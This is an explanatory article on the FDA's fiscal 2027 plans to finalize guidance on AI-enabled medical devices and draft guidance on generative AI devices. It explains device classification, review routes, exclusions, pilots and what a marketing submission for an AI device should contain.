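# The FDA's fiscal 2027 plan for guidance on AI-enabled and generative AI medical devices

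## What the FDA announced in October 2026

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices sold in the United States, including much medical software, through its Center for Devices and Radiological Health (CDRH). CDRH applies the law to individual products and also writes guidance, which explains the FDA's current thinking on topics such as what evidence a company should submit for a particular kind of device. It usually publishes guidance as a draft for public comment before issuing a final version. Each year, CDRH also lists the guidance it hopes to publish in the next fiscal year.

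CDRH published its guidance lists for fiscal 2027 on 1 October 2026, the first day of the fiscal year, which ends on 30 September 2027. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities include two AI items. CDRH plans to finalize its guidance on AI-enabled devices, which are medical devices with at least one software function that relies on an AI model. It also plans to write a first draft of guidance on generative AI devices, whose models produce new content, such as free text, instead of choosing from fixed outputs.

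The FDA published a complete draft of its guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. For generative AI devices, CDRH has published only a discussion paper, which it released in August 2026 to gather comments and which sets no policy.

### The lists for fiscal 2027

CDRH's A-list contains the guidance documents it intends to publish during the year as priorities, and its B-list contains those it will publish if resources permit. Since fiscal 2025, CDRH has also kept an "under construction" list of documents that it intends to develop at some point but has not put on either of the other lists.

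According to Taylor, the priority documents for fiscal 2027, known as the A-list, are seven final guidance documents and one draft on generative AI. Final guidance normally follows a published draft, so the generative AI document is the only A-list item that CDRH has not yet published in draft. One of the seven final documents covers robotically assisted surgical devices, for which CDRH had published a draft the week before. Guidance on pulse oximeters, the fingertip sensors that estimate blood oxygen, is in the second tier.

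Taylor paraphrases both AI items. The full title of the older one, used on the FDA's January 2025 draft ("the 2025 draft" from here on), is "Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions: Lifecycle Management Considerations and Marketing Submission Recommendations". A marketing submission is the file a company sends the FDA to get a device authorized, and "lifecycle management" means looking after the software from design through its years in use. The generative AI item has no text yet, and Taylor gives only its subject.

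Taylor says one of the seven final documents is a holdover from the year before but does not name it. It is probably not the AI guidance, which was on the B-list in the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* and has since been promoted. Strictly, a holdover would have to be one of the four final documents on the 2026 A-list. One of those, on patients' preferences, appears under 27 March 2026 in *CDRH New*, the FDA's log of updates, which suggests that CDRH has already published it. That leaves at most three candidates: validation of diagnostic tests for emerging pathogens, the use of real-world evidence (data from outside conventional trials, such as health records), and predetermined change control plans, in which the FDA authorizes certain future changes to a device in advance. The last would interest anyone selling an AI device, since AI models change often. If Taylor uses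 "holdover" more loosely, for anything on any of last year's lists, the AI guidance also qualifies.

A place on the A-list is only a statement of intent. The FDA posts an A-list and a B-list every year as one of the goals it agreed to with industry, in an arrangement under which device companies pay fees towards the cost of review. But according to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*, CDRH may drop or change a topic at any time, and it need not publish a listed document if the work would pull staff away from reviewing products on schedule. It may also publish documents that are on neither list.

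The public could comment on the fiscal 2027 lists until 30 November 2026. CDRH uses these comments partly to rank its work, so it asks people which topics matter most to them. It also accepts proposed wording for the guidance documents.

### What guidance obliges anyone to do

FDA guidance, unlike statutes and regulations, does not bind companies. A company can set aside even a final guidance document and satisfy the legal requirements some other way. Guidance does not fully bind the FDA either, but the agency's regulation on Good Guidance Practices lets staff depart from it only with a proper justification and a supervisor's agreement. The same regulation requires the FDA to publish a yearly list of possible guidance topics, as noted in AgencyIQ's *The 176 guidance documents that FDA is currently working on*.

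Final guidance still matters in practice because reviewers work from it. A company that takes a different approach has to persuade them that it is good enough, which many companies would rather avoid.

A draft guidance carries less weight than a final one. The FDA labels its drafts as not for implementation and can change anything in them after reading the comments. Companies still study drafts closely because they are often the best public sign of what reviewers are likely to ask for. When CDRH finalizes the 2025 draft, the final version will show which recommendations the agency kept and give reviewers a settled agency position to refer to, but it will not create a new legal duty.

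Guidance, whether draft or final, explains how the FDA intends to use the powers Congress has given it, but cannot add to them. This limit matters more for generative AI than for most topics because some of the ideas now under discussion may go beyond those powers.

### Devices, risk classes and review routes

All of this applies only to products that are legally medical devices. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing paper for a committee of outside advisers, cites section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which defines a device as an instrument, machine, implant or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease.

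The word "intends" matters because much of a product's legal treatment depends on its intended use, meaning what the maker says it is for. The FDA can also infer that use from the product's design or from how a company distributes it. Software that only handles a hospital's administrative work is generally not a device, while software that analyses a particular patient's data and recommends a treatment generally is, even if both run on the same underlying AI model.

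The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices carry the lowest risk. They must follow the basic rules that apply to all devices, and most need no review before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk, and the FDA usually adds requirements specific to the type of device, such as particular tests or labelling. Class III devices carry the highest risk and face the strictest requirements.

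A device that does need review reaches the market by one of these routes:

- **510(k).** This route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have a "predicate", a comparable device already legally on the market. The company has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to the predicate, which means that it has the same intended use and that any differences in technology leave it as safe and effective.
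- **De Novo.** This route is for low- to moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The company asks the FDA to classify a new type of device, and once the FDA agrees, later products can use that device as their predicate.
- **Premarket approval.** This route is for high-risk devices. Comparison with an older product is not enough here, and the company has to supply scientific evidence that its own device is safe and effective.

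A company whose product resembles one already on sale has an easier regulatory route than a company whose product does something new. The FDA expects some generative AI devices to do new things, such as offering diagnoses across many branches of medicine. A device with a new intended use of that sort needs De Novo classification or premarket approval.

### Why generative AI is harder to review

By September 2026, the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but no generative AI devices, a spokesperson for its parent department told MedTech Dive. Medical Device Network had put the total at 1,250 during 2025.

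MedTech Dive reported that the FDA has given "breakthrough" status to a handful of generative AI tools, including features from Aidoc and from a subsidiary of Radiology Partners that interpret chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. The status brings closer contact with reviewers and faster handling, but a device still has to pass review before the FDA authorizes it.

A program that looks at one type of head scan and either flags suspected bleeding or does not is easy to test. The developer collects a few thousand scans for which doctors have already established the right answer, runs the program on them, and counts the bleeds it caught and the false alarms it raised. Anyone who repeats the test with the same program and scans should get the same numbers. The test can still go wrong, for example if the scans come from hospitals that differ from the ones where the program will be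 used, but everyone can agree on what it measured.

Most conventional AI devices roughly fit this description. They outline an organ in an image, sort cases into categories, or estimate a patient's risk.

A doctor using a diagnostic chatbot might describe a patient in free text, add laboratory results and vital signs, and receive a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. The FDA used much the same example in its 2024 briefing paper and pointed out that the chatbot may receive a combination of inputs that did not occur during development. No set of test cases can cover everything a doctor might type, so the tester has to choose a sample and argue that good results on it carry over to the rest. This requires a much bigger inference than it did with the head scans.

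The outputs are also harder to test. Many generative models give different answers to the same question, so one correct answer proves less than it would for the scan program. If the chatbot gets a certain case wrong one time in twenty, a tester would have to run that case 59 times to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error at least once. A developer can reduce or eliminate this variation, but that helps little if rewording the question slightly changes the answer. Grading is harder too. A flag is right or wrong, but two paragraphs can differ in every sentence and both be acceptable, or match almost word for word but give different doses.

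Hallucinations, which are false but plausible content produced by a model, can affect a device's function as well as its accuracy. The FDA gives the example of a tool meant to summarize a conversation between a patient and a clinician. If the summary includes a diagnosis that nobody raised, the tool has in effect made a diagnosis, which is a different and riskier function from the one its maker described. Device regulation depends heavily on intended use, so a product that can go beyond its intended use is hard to classify. This seems a deeper problem than the testing problem, because a larger test set will not fix it.

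A further complication is that many generative products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that usually comes from a firm other than the device maker. The device maker may know little about the model's training data and may have little say over when the model changes. The FDA already warns in its guidance on off-the-shelf software that a manufacturer who buys in software "generally gives up software life cycle control" while remaining responsible for the safety of the device. A manufacturer that uses a foundation model gives up even more control. At the time of the November 2024 briefing paper, the FDA had never authorized an AI device with an "unlocked" model, one that goes on learning after release.

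The usual evidence is less informative about generative devices than about conventional ones, but none of this shows that generative devices are less safe. In the August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by Digital Health Insights, CDRH acknowledges that evaluation methods built for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not be appropriate for them.

### How generative AI reached the A-list

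CDRH has been asking outsiders about this for two years. Its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, first met on 20 and 21 November 2024 to discuss generative AI devices, from design to use. In its briefing paper for that meeting, the FDA said it was unsure how to judge the risk of a device, and so how to classify it, when the limits of its intended use are unclear. It was also unsure what should count as evidence that such a device is safe and effective, before and after sale.

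The committee met again on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. Much of the worry concerned products that the FDA does not review. William Agnew, who studies AI ethics at Carnegie Mellon University, told the committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, MedTech Dive reported. In one survey of people who use large language models, nearly a quarter had used them for mental health. General chatbots that are not marketed for treatment mostly fall outside the device rules, so new guidance on generative AI devices might not cover the products that most worried these speakers.

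The discussion paper followed on 18 August 2026. The Digital Health Center of Excellence, which leads CDRH's work on software, published it as FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions for the public, by the count in Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026). They cover assessing risk, evaluating devices before sale, monitoring them afterwards, confidential files through which the makers of foundation models could inform the FDA directly, and AI agents. The idea that drew the most attention was to assess a device somewhat as the medical profession assesses its doctors, which Axios used for its headline, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026).

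CDRH states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not propose or carry out any change in policy. It also says the paper does not convey what CDRH expects of companies, including what evidence it will want in future marketing submissions. A developer may therefore find the paper useful for thinking about its test plan, but cannot cite it to an FDA reviewer as proof that the plan meets the agency's expectations.

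The generative AI draft could also differ a good deal from the paper, because CDRH put it on its A-list on 1 October 2026, before the comment period had ended. The FDA took comments on the paper until 19 October and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Deciding to write guidance before all the comments were in was not improper, since the paper's stated purpose was to inform future guidance.

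In the remaining disclaimer, CDRH leaves open whether the approaches in the paper fall within the FDA's existing legal authority or would need new authority from Congress. The agency had already mentioned exploring options that might require new powers in the 2024 briefing paper. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, thinks the proposals for design, development and review before sale appear to fit within existing processes, but the ideas for controlling devices after sale may need new authority.

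If Lenz is right, the gap is a problem for one of the paper's larger ideas, that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This approach makes sense only if the FDA can require the monitoring. In October 2026 a senator released draft legislation that would give the FDA new authorities over AI, as reported in RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. CDRH plans to publish its draft guidance by 30 September 2027. Unless Congress passes legislation before then, that guidance can rely only on the powers the FDA already has.

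## Deciding whether a product needs FDA review, and by which route

A company with a new AI product for health care may not need a marketing submission, for any of three reasons. The product may have no medical purpose, in which case it is not a device. Congress may have excluded that kind of software from the device definition. Or the product may be a kind of device for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules. It makes sense to check these in order, because a statutory exclusion is safer to rely on than a policy the FDA can withdraw.

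The company has to do this separately for each function of the product. Hospital software might schedule scans and also look for tumors in them. Only the tumor search is a device function, and selling the two together does not make scheduling a device function.

Whether the product uses AI does not matter at this stage. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that AI alone does not make a product a device. A language model sold as a general writing aid is not a device, but an app that its maker advertises for diagnosing skin disease is one, even if it runs on the same model.

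### Software that Congress excluded

In December 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device. These include administrative software, such as billing and scheduling programs, and software for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle, provided that it is unrelated to diagnosing, preventing or treating disease. The act also excluded some clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians make decisions about a patient's care.

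Many generative AI products for doctors will depend on the decision support exclusion. The current account of it is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a final guidance document dated 29 January 2026. To qualify, a software function has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system of sensors.
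2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

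The ban on images and signals is stricter than it looks. The FDA treats a single laboratory glucose result as medical information but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern, and it acknowledges a continuum between the two. In one of its examples, software that reads five successive heartbeat intervals from a portable heart monitor is a device, even though it only flags a possible irregularity and recommends further tests. A photograph taken for a nonmedical purpose becomes a medical image once software analyzes it for a medical purpose. Many current chatbots accept photographs, so a developer who wants to use this exclusion would have to keep photographs out of the function.

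The FDA uses "medical information" to mean roughly what clinicians would discuss with each other or with a patient. Well-understood and accepted sources, such as peer-reviewed literature or clinical guidelines, must support the information's relevance to care. This requirement could be hard to meet for a product whose model learned from a huge and partly undisclosed body of text. The FDA gives the example of software that drafts a diagnostic recommendation for a radiology report, which remains a device if it draws on information that nobody can trace to accepted sources.

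The exclusion covers only software for health care professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers meets the device definition, although the FDA may decline to enforce the rules under another policy. Software for professionals does not qualify for the exclusion if its maker intends it to replace or direct the professional's judgment.

To allow independent review, the FDA recommends that the developer describe the intended users and patients, the inputs the software needs, how the developer built and validated the algorithm, and what data it used. The output should also alert the clinician to missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions fails the independent review criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time to check its output. The FDA also cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion, which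 grows under time pressure.

In one of its examples, the FDA concludes that a program that recommends follow-up options after a mammogram is a device because the developer discloses too little about it. The developer trained the program on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, the use is not urgent, and the intended users have enough training. But the developer does not disclose exactly which information the program takes from the patient's record, whether the validation data were independent of the development data, or which variables drove a recommendation.

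A generative product may have more trouble here than the mammogram program. Its developer can show the doctor which guidelines the model retrieved, and the model can write out its reasons, but a language model can give a plausible reason that did not determine its answer. The guidance lists AI among the methods a developer may need to describe but does not address this problem. A cautious developer would have the doctor check the answer against the retrieved sources and the patient's data rather than rely on the model's stated reasons.

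### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued revised guidance on decision support and wellness products on 6 January 2026, then reissued the decision support document on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not seek public comment first, which they call unusual for changes of this size. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation.

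The FDA issued its previous decision support guidance in September 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of that guidance, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute.

The most useful change for developers concerns software that gives a clinician one recommendation instead of a list. The FDA still reads the statute to mean that software that offers a single specific diagnosis or treatment falls outside the exclusion. But according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria.

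One of the new examples is software that gives a clinician a list of possible diagnoses based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, or a single diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. This software resembles the diagnostic chatbot for doctors that the FDA used in 2024 to illustrate how hard generative devices are to evaluate. If such a chatbot doesn't analyze images or handle urgent cases, and the doctor can actually check the basis for its suggestions, it might reach the market without FDA review.

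Small differences in function can determine whether the FDA oversees a product. The agency does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from smoking history, blood pressure and similar facts. If the same software predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, the agency will treat it as a device that needs oversight.

Among wellness products, Congress excluded only software from the definition of a medical device. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that physical products for the same purposes rely on the FDA choosing not to enforce its device requirements. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now expressly extends this policy to wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, oxygen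 saturation or blood glucose.

The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) sets the conditions. The sensor must not pierce the skin, and the product must not replace an authorized device or guide medical care. If it displays values that look like clinical ones, the maker must have validated them. The product may suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, but it may not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA says that coverage by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

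The new text is not entirely clear about whether a product's labelling may name a disease. In one passage, the FDA accepts the claim that healthy habits "may help living well with type 2 diabetes". In another, which follows the new conditions for sensors, it rules out any product whose labelling refers to specific diseases. The second passage may apply only to sensor products, but a developer who plans to mention diabetes should ask the FDA.

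### Four products, worked through

A tool that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's note is probably not a device if it only records what the doctor and patient said, because its purpose is documentary. If it also suggests diagnoses to the doctor, that function has to meet the four decision support criteria. If it analyzes the sound of the patient's cough to detect bronchitis, it is a device, because the FDA treats recorded coughs as a signal. The August discussion paper does not give developers the greater certainty they want. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) criticizes CDRH for leaving open which generative functions are devices.

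Dexcom's product is harder to classify. In 2024, the company gave its over-the-counter glucose sensors a generative AI feature that analyzes users' data and offers personalized wellness recommendations. According to MedTech Dive, Dexcom said the feature did not need a premarket submission. The likely basis for this is the exclusion for lifestyle software. The decision support exclusion cannot apply, because the feature uses continuous glucose data and addresses the wearer. The sensor is a device, but the advice can be a separate, non-device function as long as it is limited to topics such as food, sleep and exercise.

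That argument does not extend to screening for a disease, which is a medical purpose even if the product resembles a wellness tool. In July 2026, the FDA admitted the Dexcom Glucose Health Program to a pilot for devices that the agency has not yet authorized for the use in question. According to FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026), the program offers "AI insights" and helps screen for prediabetes and type 2 diabetes.

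General commercial chatbots mostly escape FDA review, even when they answer questions about chest pain, because their makers offer them for conversation, writing and much else, and do not say that they are for diagnosis. The user supplies the medical purpose. The lack of review worries Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, who told MedTech Dive that she considers these chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants more oversight of chatbots whether or not their makers market them for health.

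There is a serious case for leaving general chatbots out of FDA review. People also look up their symptoms on search engines and in medical encyclopedias, which the FDA does not review. The agency judges a device against a stated use, and a general chatbot has thousands of uses, most of them unrelated to medicine. If every change to the underlying model needed a medical review, the FDA would in effect be supervising general software. Gil Abinader's proposal would probably need new legislation, since the current definition of a device depends on intent.

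These arguments support the claim that device review is the wrong tool more strongly than the claim that there is no problem. They also leave an odd incentive, because a company that builds a symptom checker for patients, tests it carefully and markets it as one may need authorization, while a general chatbot that gives the same patient the same answer does not. But the FDA can look past a maker's stated purpose, so a company that adds a symptom-checking mode to its chatbot or promotes it to patients for diagnosis would have a much weaker claim to be selling a general product.

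A tool that gives a patient a new insulin dose is the easiest of the four cases to decide. The FDA's decision support guidance includes a nearly identical example, a calculator that works out a dose from the patient's meals, glucose reading and planned activity. The calculator is a device because it serves a patient and supports an urgent decision. The wellness policy doesn't exempt the tool either, because it excludes products whose outputs guide medication doses. The maker therefore needs FDA authorization, which at least one company with a conversational product has obtained.

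### What the FDA cleared in UpDoc

The FDA cleared UpDoc (K253281), an insulin management product for adults with type 2 diabetes, on 23 December 2025. Patients can talk or type to its UpDoc Agent. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites the clearance as proof that a narrow, supervised function based on a large language model can be cleared through the 510(k) route. Innolitics is a consultancy that sells help with such submissions. Yet the US health department told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not authorized any generative AI device.

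The FDA's own documents explain most of the conflict. In the summary attached to the clearance letter, FDA (2025), the company describes UpDoc as a drug dose calculator. A health care provider uses a web portal to set the treatment plan, including the insulin type, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets and adjustment rules. The patient reports glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. The software computes the next dose from the provider's rules and, by default, limits each change to 20 percent. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

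The voice and chat functions collect this information and deliver the resulting instructions, but they do not choose the dose. The terms "artificial intelligence" and "language model" do not appear in the clearance letter, its summary, or FDA's separate review, the *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The review does require later modifications to keep the dosing logic "deterministic", meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

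The FDA therefore cleared a rule-based insulin calculator with a conversational interface. Innolitics itself describes the product as "conversation on the outside and a deterministic protocol on the inside". The conversational part may well run on a language model, but the clearance documents do not establish that. If it does, both statements can still be true, provided the health department counts only devices in which generative AI performs the medical function. MedTech Dive seems to have read the department's statement that way, since it wrote that no device on the market uses the technology "in a regulated way". The statement would be harder to defend if the definition covered any device with a generative component.

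UpDoc is a useful precedent for other developers who want to put a conversational interface around fixed medical rules, but not for those who want a language model to decide the dose.

### Routes open before the guidance exists

A company whose product needs review can first ask the FDA for advice through a pre-submission, in which it sends specific questions about its plans and receives written feedback, often with a meeting. This is especially valuable for generative AI, where little is settled. In October 2024, Innolitics used one to ask whether a language model separate from the device could grade test results, and whether repeating a test every night would catch an unannounced change by the model's supplier. The FDA's answers can keep a company from running the wrong study, but they do not authorize the product or commit the agency to accepting the eventual evidence.

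The company should then look for a predicate, which would open the 510(k) route. The predicate does not have to use the same technology, so the absence of authorized generative devices does not rule out this route. UpDoc's predicate was the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator in which patients enter data by keypad. Both products had the same intended use, and UpDoc obtained clearance with software, cybersecurity and usability testing but no clinical study. A company whose generative model makes the medical judgment cannot count on so little evidence being enough. A 510(k) clearance covers only the intended use in the submission, so UpDoc could not use its clearance to start treating type 1 diabetes.

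If no suitable predicate exists and the risk is low to moderate, the company can make a De Novo request. To succeed, it has to persuade the FDA about what evidence and controls the new type of device needs. It can then sell the device, but competitors can use that device as their predicate. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig" and that many companies are sticking to functions outside device regulation until the FDA clarifies its expectations.

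A manufacturer may have to seek authorization for a generative AI device before the FDA issues guidance. Covington points out that the FDA authorized the first predetermined change control plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly provided for them and the agency wrote guidance. The first generative AI authorizations could likewise set expectations, whether or not the planned draft guidance appears on time.

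Breakthrough designation can help with any of these submissions. It is for devices that could treat or diagnose life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions more effectively, and that meet a further test, such as offering a significant advantage over existing alternatives. The chest X-ray products from Aidoc and the Radiology Partners subsidiary have it, as does a Modella AI tool that analyzes pathology images together with clinical data, according to MedTech Dive. All analyze medical images, so none could use the decision support exclusion. The designation brings faster handling but does not lower the legal standard for authorization, and it is not a finding that the device works.

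### TEMPO: use before authorization

The Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes pilot, or TEMPO, lets companies supply unauthorized devices for patient care. The FDA announced it in December 2025 alongside ACCESS, a Medicare payment model for technology-supported care of chronic conditions. A manufacturer in the pilot can ask the agency not to enforce certain requirements, including premarket authorization and the rules for investigational devices.

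According to FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot Frequently Asked Questions*, the permission applies only when the manufacturer offers the device to or through organizations taking part in ACCESS. The device must support outpatient treatment under a clinician's supervision, must not present a potential for serious risk, and must address one of the pilot's conditions, which include diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic musculoskeletal pain, depression and anxiety. The FDA plans to choose roughly 40 manufacturers, about ten in each of four clinical areas.

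Manufacturers must collect data on the device's performance, and the FDA expects them to use those data in a later marketing submission. A company that wants to sell the same device for the same use outside ACCESS still needs authorization. The FDA says it has not evaluated whether the selected devices are effective for their uses in the pilot. Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* explains that care organizations must obtain enhanced consent from patients.

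Limbic is the pilot participant most relevant to generative AI. Its service, Unpacked, uses an AI voice agent to deliver 20-minute sessions of cognitive behavioral therapy by telephone to Medicare patients, with clinician oversight, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Limbic joined in August 2026 with SonderMind, another behavioral health company, bringing the number of participants to four, MedTech Dive reported. A generative AI product is therefore entering supervised care with the FDA's knowledge before the agency has authorized any such device. The pilot lets the FDA test, on a small scale, an idea from its discussion paper that closer monitoring in use might make up for less certainty beforehand.

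In *New FDA Digital Health Pilot, Same FDA Enforcement Discretion* (2025), lawyers at Morgan Lewis doubted whether companies would gain much from taking part, arguing that the FDA gave little concrete detail about the benefits. Medicare may be the stronger attraction. Companies have often struggled to get digital health products paid for even after authorization, and ACCESS could provide either payment or the evidence to support it. That could matter a lot to a company with no revenue and no clear predicate, while one with a straightforward 510(k) has less reason to accept the restrictions.

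### Utah's prescription renewal pilot

Utah has its own pilot program that lets an AI system renew patients' prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications.

Utah can relax its own rules on prescribing, but it cannot waive federal device law. The FDA's published position on software for patients suggests that the agency would treat such a system as a device, because it makes treatment decisions for patients. If so, a company in the Utah program would need either FDA authorization or a decision by the agency not to enforce that law, and the state's approval does not show that the company has either.

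## Preparing a marketing submission for an AI-enabled device

A company whose product needs FDA review has to prepare a marketing submission. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is the fullest public account of what the agency would like a submission for an AI product to include. It covers 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval submissions, and supplements the FDA's general guidance on device software. The FDA based the draft partly on its experience reviewing AI devices, so it probably reflects questions that reviewers already ask.

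A hypothetical company makes software that checks chest X-rays for collapsed lungs. When it detects a possible case, it moves that X-ray to the top of the radiologist's reading list. The company plans to submit a 510(k), and its predicate could be a product without AI if the AI does not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness.

Companies send nearly all 510(k) submissions through eSTAR, an interactive PDF form. The FDA suggests the following place for each part of the AI documentation:

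| Part of the 2025 draft | Where it goes in the submission |
|---|---|
| Device description | Device description |
| User interface | Software description |
| Labelling | Labelling |
| Risk assessment | Risk management file |
| Data management | Software description (development data); performance testing (test data) |
| Model description and development | Software description |
| Validation | Performance testing, with software tests in the software documentation |
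| Performance monitoring plan | Risk management file |
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Public summary | Administrative information |

The word "validation" can cause confusion anywhere in a submission. AI developers often use it for the tuning stage, when they adjust a model and compare versions. To the FDA, it means objective evidence that the device consistently meets the requirements of its intended use. A reviewer may mistake good tuning results labeled "validation" for proof about the finished device, so the FDA asks companies to call all training and tuning work "development".

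### Device description, interface and labelling

In the device description, the company states that the product uses AI and explains what the AI does. It lists the inputs and outputs, the compatible X-ray machines, the intended users and their training, and when in a patient's care the output appears. It also compares the degree of automation with current practice. Reviewers need this context to judge safety. A missed collapsed lung matters less if a radiologist will read every X-ray within the hour than if a junior doctor sends patients home because the tool flagged nothing.

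Companies are often vague about who the users are. The American College of Radiology (2025) complained in comments on the draft that public summaries name a "healthcare professional" or even the "healthcare system" as the user of products whose output seems to need a specialist. The college wants whoever interprets the output to be qualified to do the same work without the AI, because only such a person can catch its mistakes. That rule would benefit radiologists, and it would exclude some places where the tool could help most, such as a small hospital with no radiologist at night. But the college is right that human review offers little protection if the reviewer cannot recognize the AI's mistakes. A company that wants emergency doctors to use its tool should say so and test it with them.

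The submission also needs to cover adjustable settings. If a hospital lowers the alert threshold, the tool will catch more collapsed lungs but also raise more false alarms. The FDA asks who may change the setting, how users can tell which one is active, and how well the device performs at each. Testing only the factory setting doesn't show how the device performs at the others.

The company can document the user interface with screenshots, sample reports, a description of the steps a user takes, or a recorded video. Reviewers use these to see what information reaches the user and when. The timing matters most if the company relies on an on-screen message to prevent a mistake, because a message that appears after the doctor has acted can't prevent it.

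The labelling must meet the legal requirement for adequate directions for use. For an AI device, the FDA recommends that it also describe the development and test data, the performance overall and in important subgroups, and all known limitations. Installation instructions need to be precise because, as the FDA points out, a hospital and a manufacturer may both have a data field called "sex", with one recording sex at birth and the other self-reported sex.

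The FDA warns that disclosing a device's weakness may not be enough on its own when the clinical risk is significant, for example if the device performs poorly in part of the population it is meant for. It also warns about displays meant to explain a result. A heat map over the lung may look convincing while highlighting the wrong area, so the company should test whether it helps or misleads the intended users.

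The FDA suggests, but does not require, presenting much of this information in a model card, a short structured summary of a device's purpose, data, performance and limits.

### Risk assessment

The company identifies what could go wrong in normal use and when something fails, including through user error. It estimates each risk, reduces any that is unacceptable, and documents this work in a risk management file. The FDA refers companies to ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, and to AAMI CR34971, which applies it to AI.

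The FDA pays particular attention to information that users lack or misunderstand. For example, a radiologist may start to treat an unflagged X-ray as healthy, although the tool misses some collapsed lungs. A technician may connect the tool to a type of X-ray machine that the company never tested it with.

A warning in the manual may not be enough to address such risks. If a company uses a usability study to support a warning, screen message or training course, the FDA says the study should show that users can find the information and apply it. When a mistake in a task could cause serious harm, the company has to do human factors validation, which tests how intended users interact with the device. For less critical tasks, it may choose its own method, as long as it sets the protocol in advance and can justify it.

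### Data management

The FDA regards the model as part of an AI device's mechanism of action, so reviewers look closely at the data used to develop it. The company names the clinical sites, gives the dates and size of each dataset, describes its limitations, and explains how the data was cleaned. The company can remove duplicates and faulty records from the training data, but it should process the test data only in ways that reflect what the device will encounter in use. If staff remove blurred X-rays by hand before the test, the results will overstate how well the device performs in hospitals, where it will have to process blurred X-rays.

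**Separation of training and test data.** A patient with a collapsed lung may have several X-rays within a few days. If a company randomly sets aside a fifth of its X-rays for testing, some patients will appear in both the training and test sets, and the tool may score better because it was trained on images of the same chests. Dividing the data by patient solves that problem, but both sets still reflect the same hospital's machines and practices. The FDA therefore says that test data should generally come from sites that did not supply development data, and that developers should not have access to the test data. It suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical validation.

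A company can use foreign test data, but it has to explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The FDA says AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because models can be more sensitive to peculiarities in the data.

**Bias.** Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, and many archived X-rays show the tube already in place. A model trained on these X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung. It will score well on the archive but may fail on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis. The FDA gives a similar example in which photographs of melanomas include a ruler. Testing at other hospitals may not expose the problem, since they use chest tubes too. The company has to anticipate the shortcut and measure performance separately on X-rays without tubes.

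The **reference standard** is the best available evidence of each patient's true condition, against which the company scores the device. A CT scan can reveal small collapses that a chest X-ray misses, but doctors order CT only for some patients, and a test limited to those patients may not show how the device performs on the rest. If the company instead asks three radiologists to read each X-ray, the FDA wants to know their qualifications, what information they had, whether they saw each other's answers or the device's, how much they disagreed and how the company settled disagreements.

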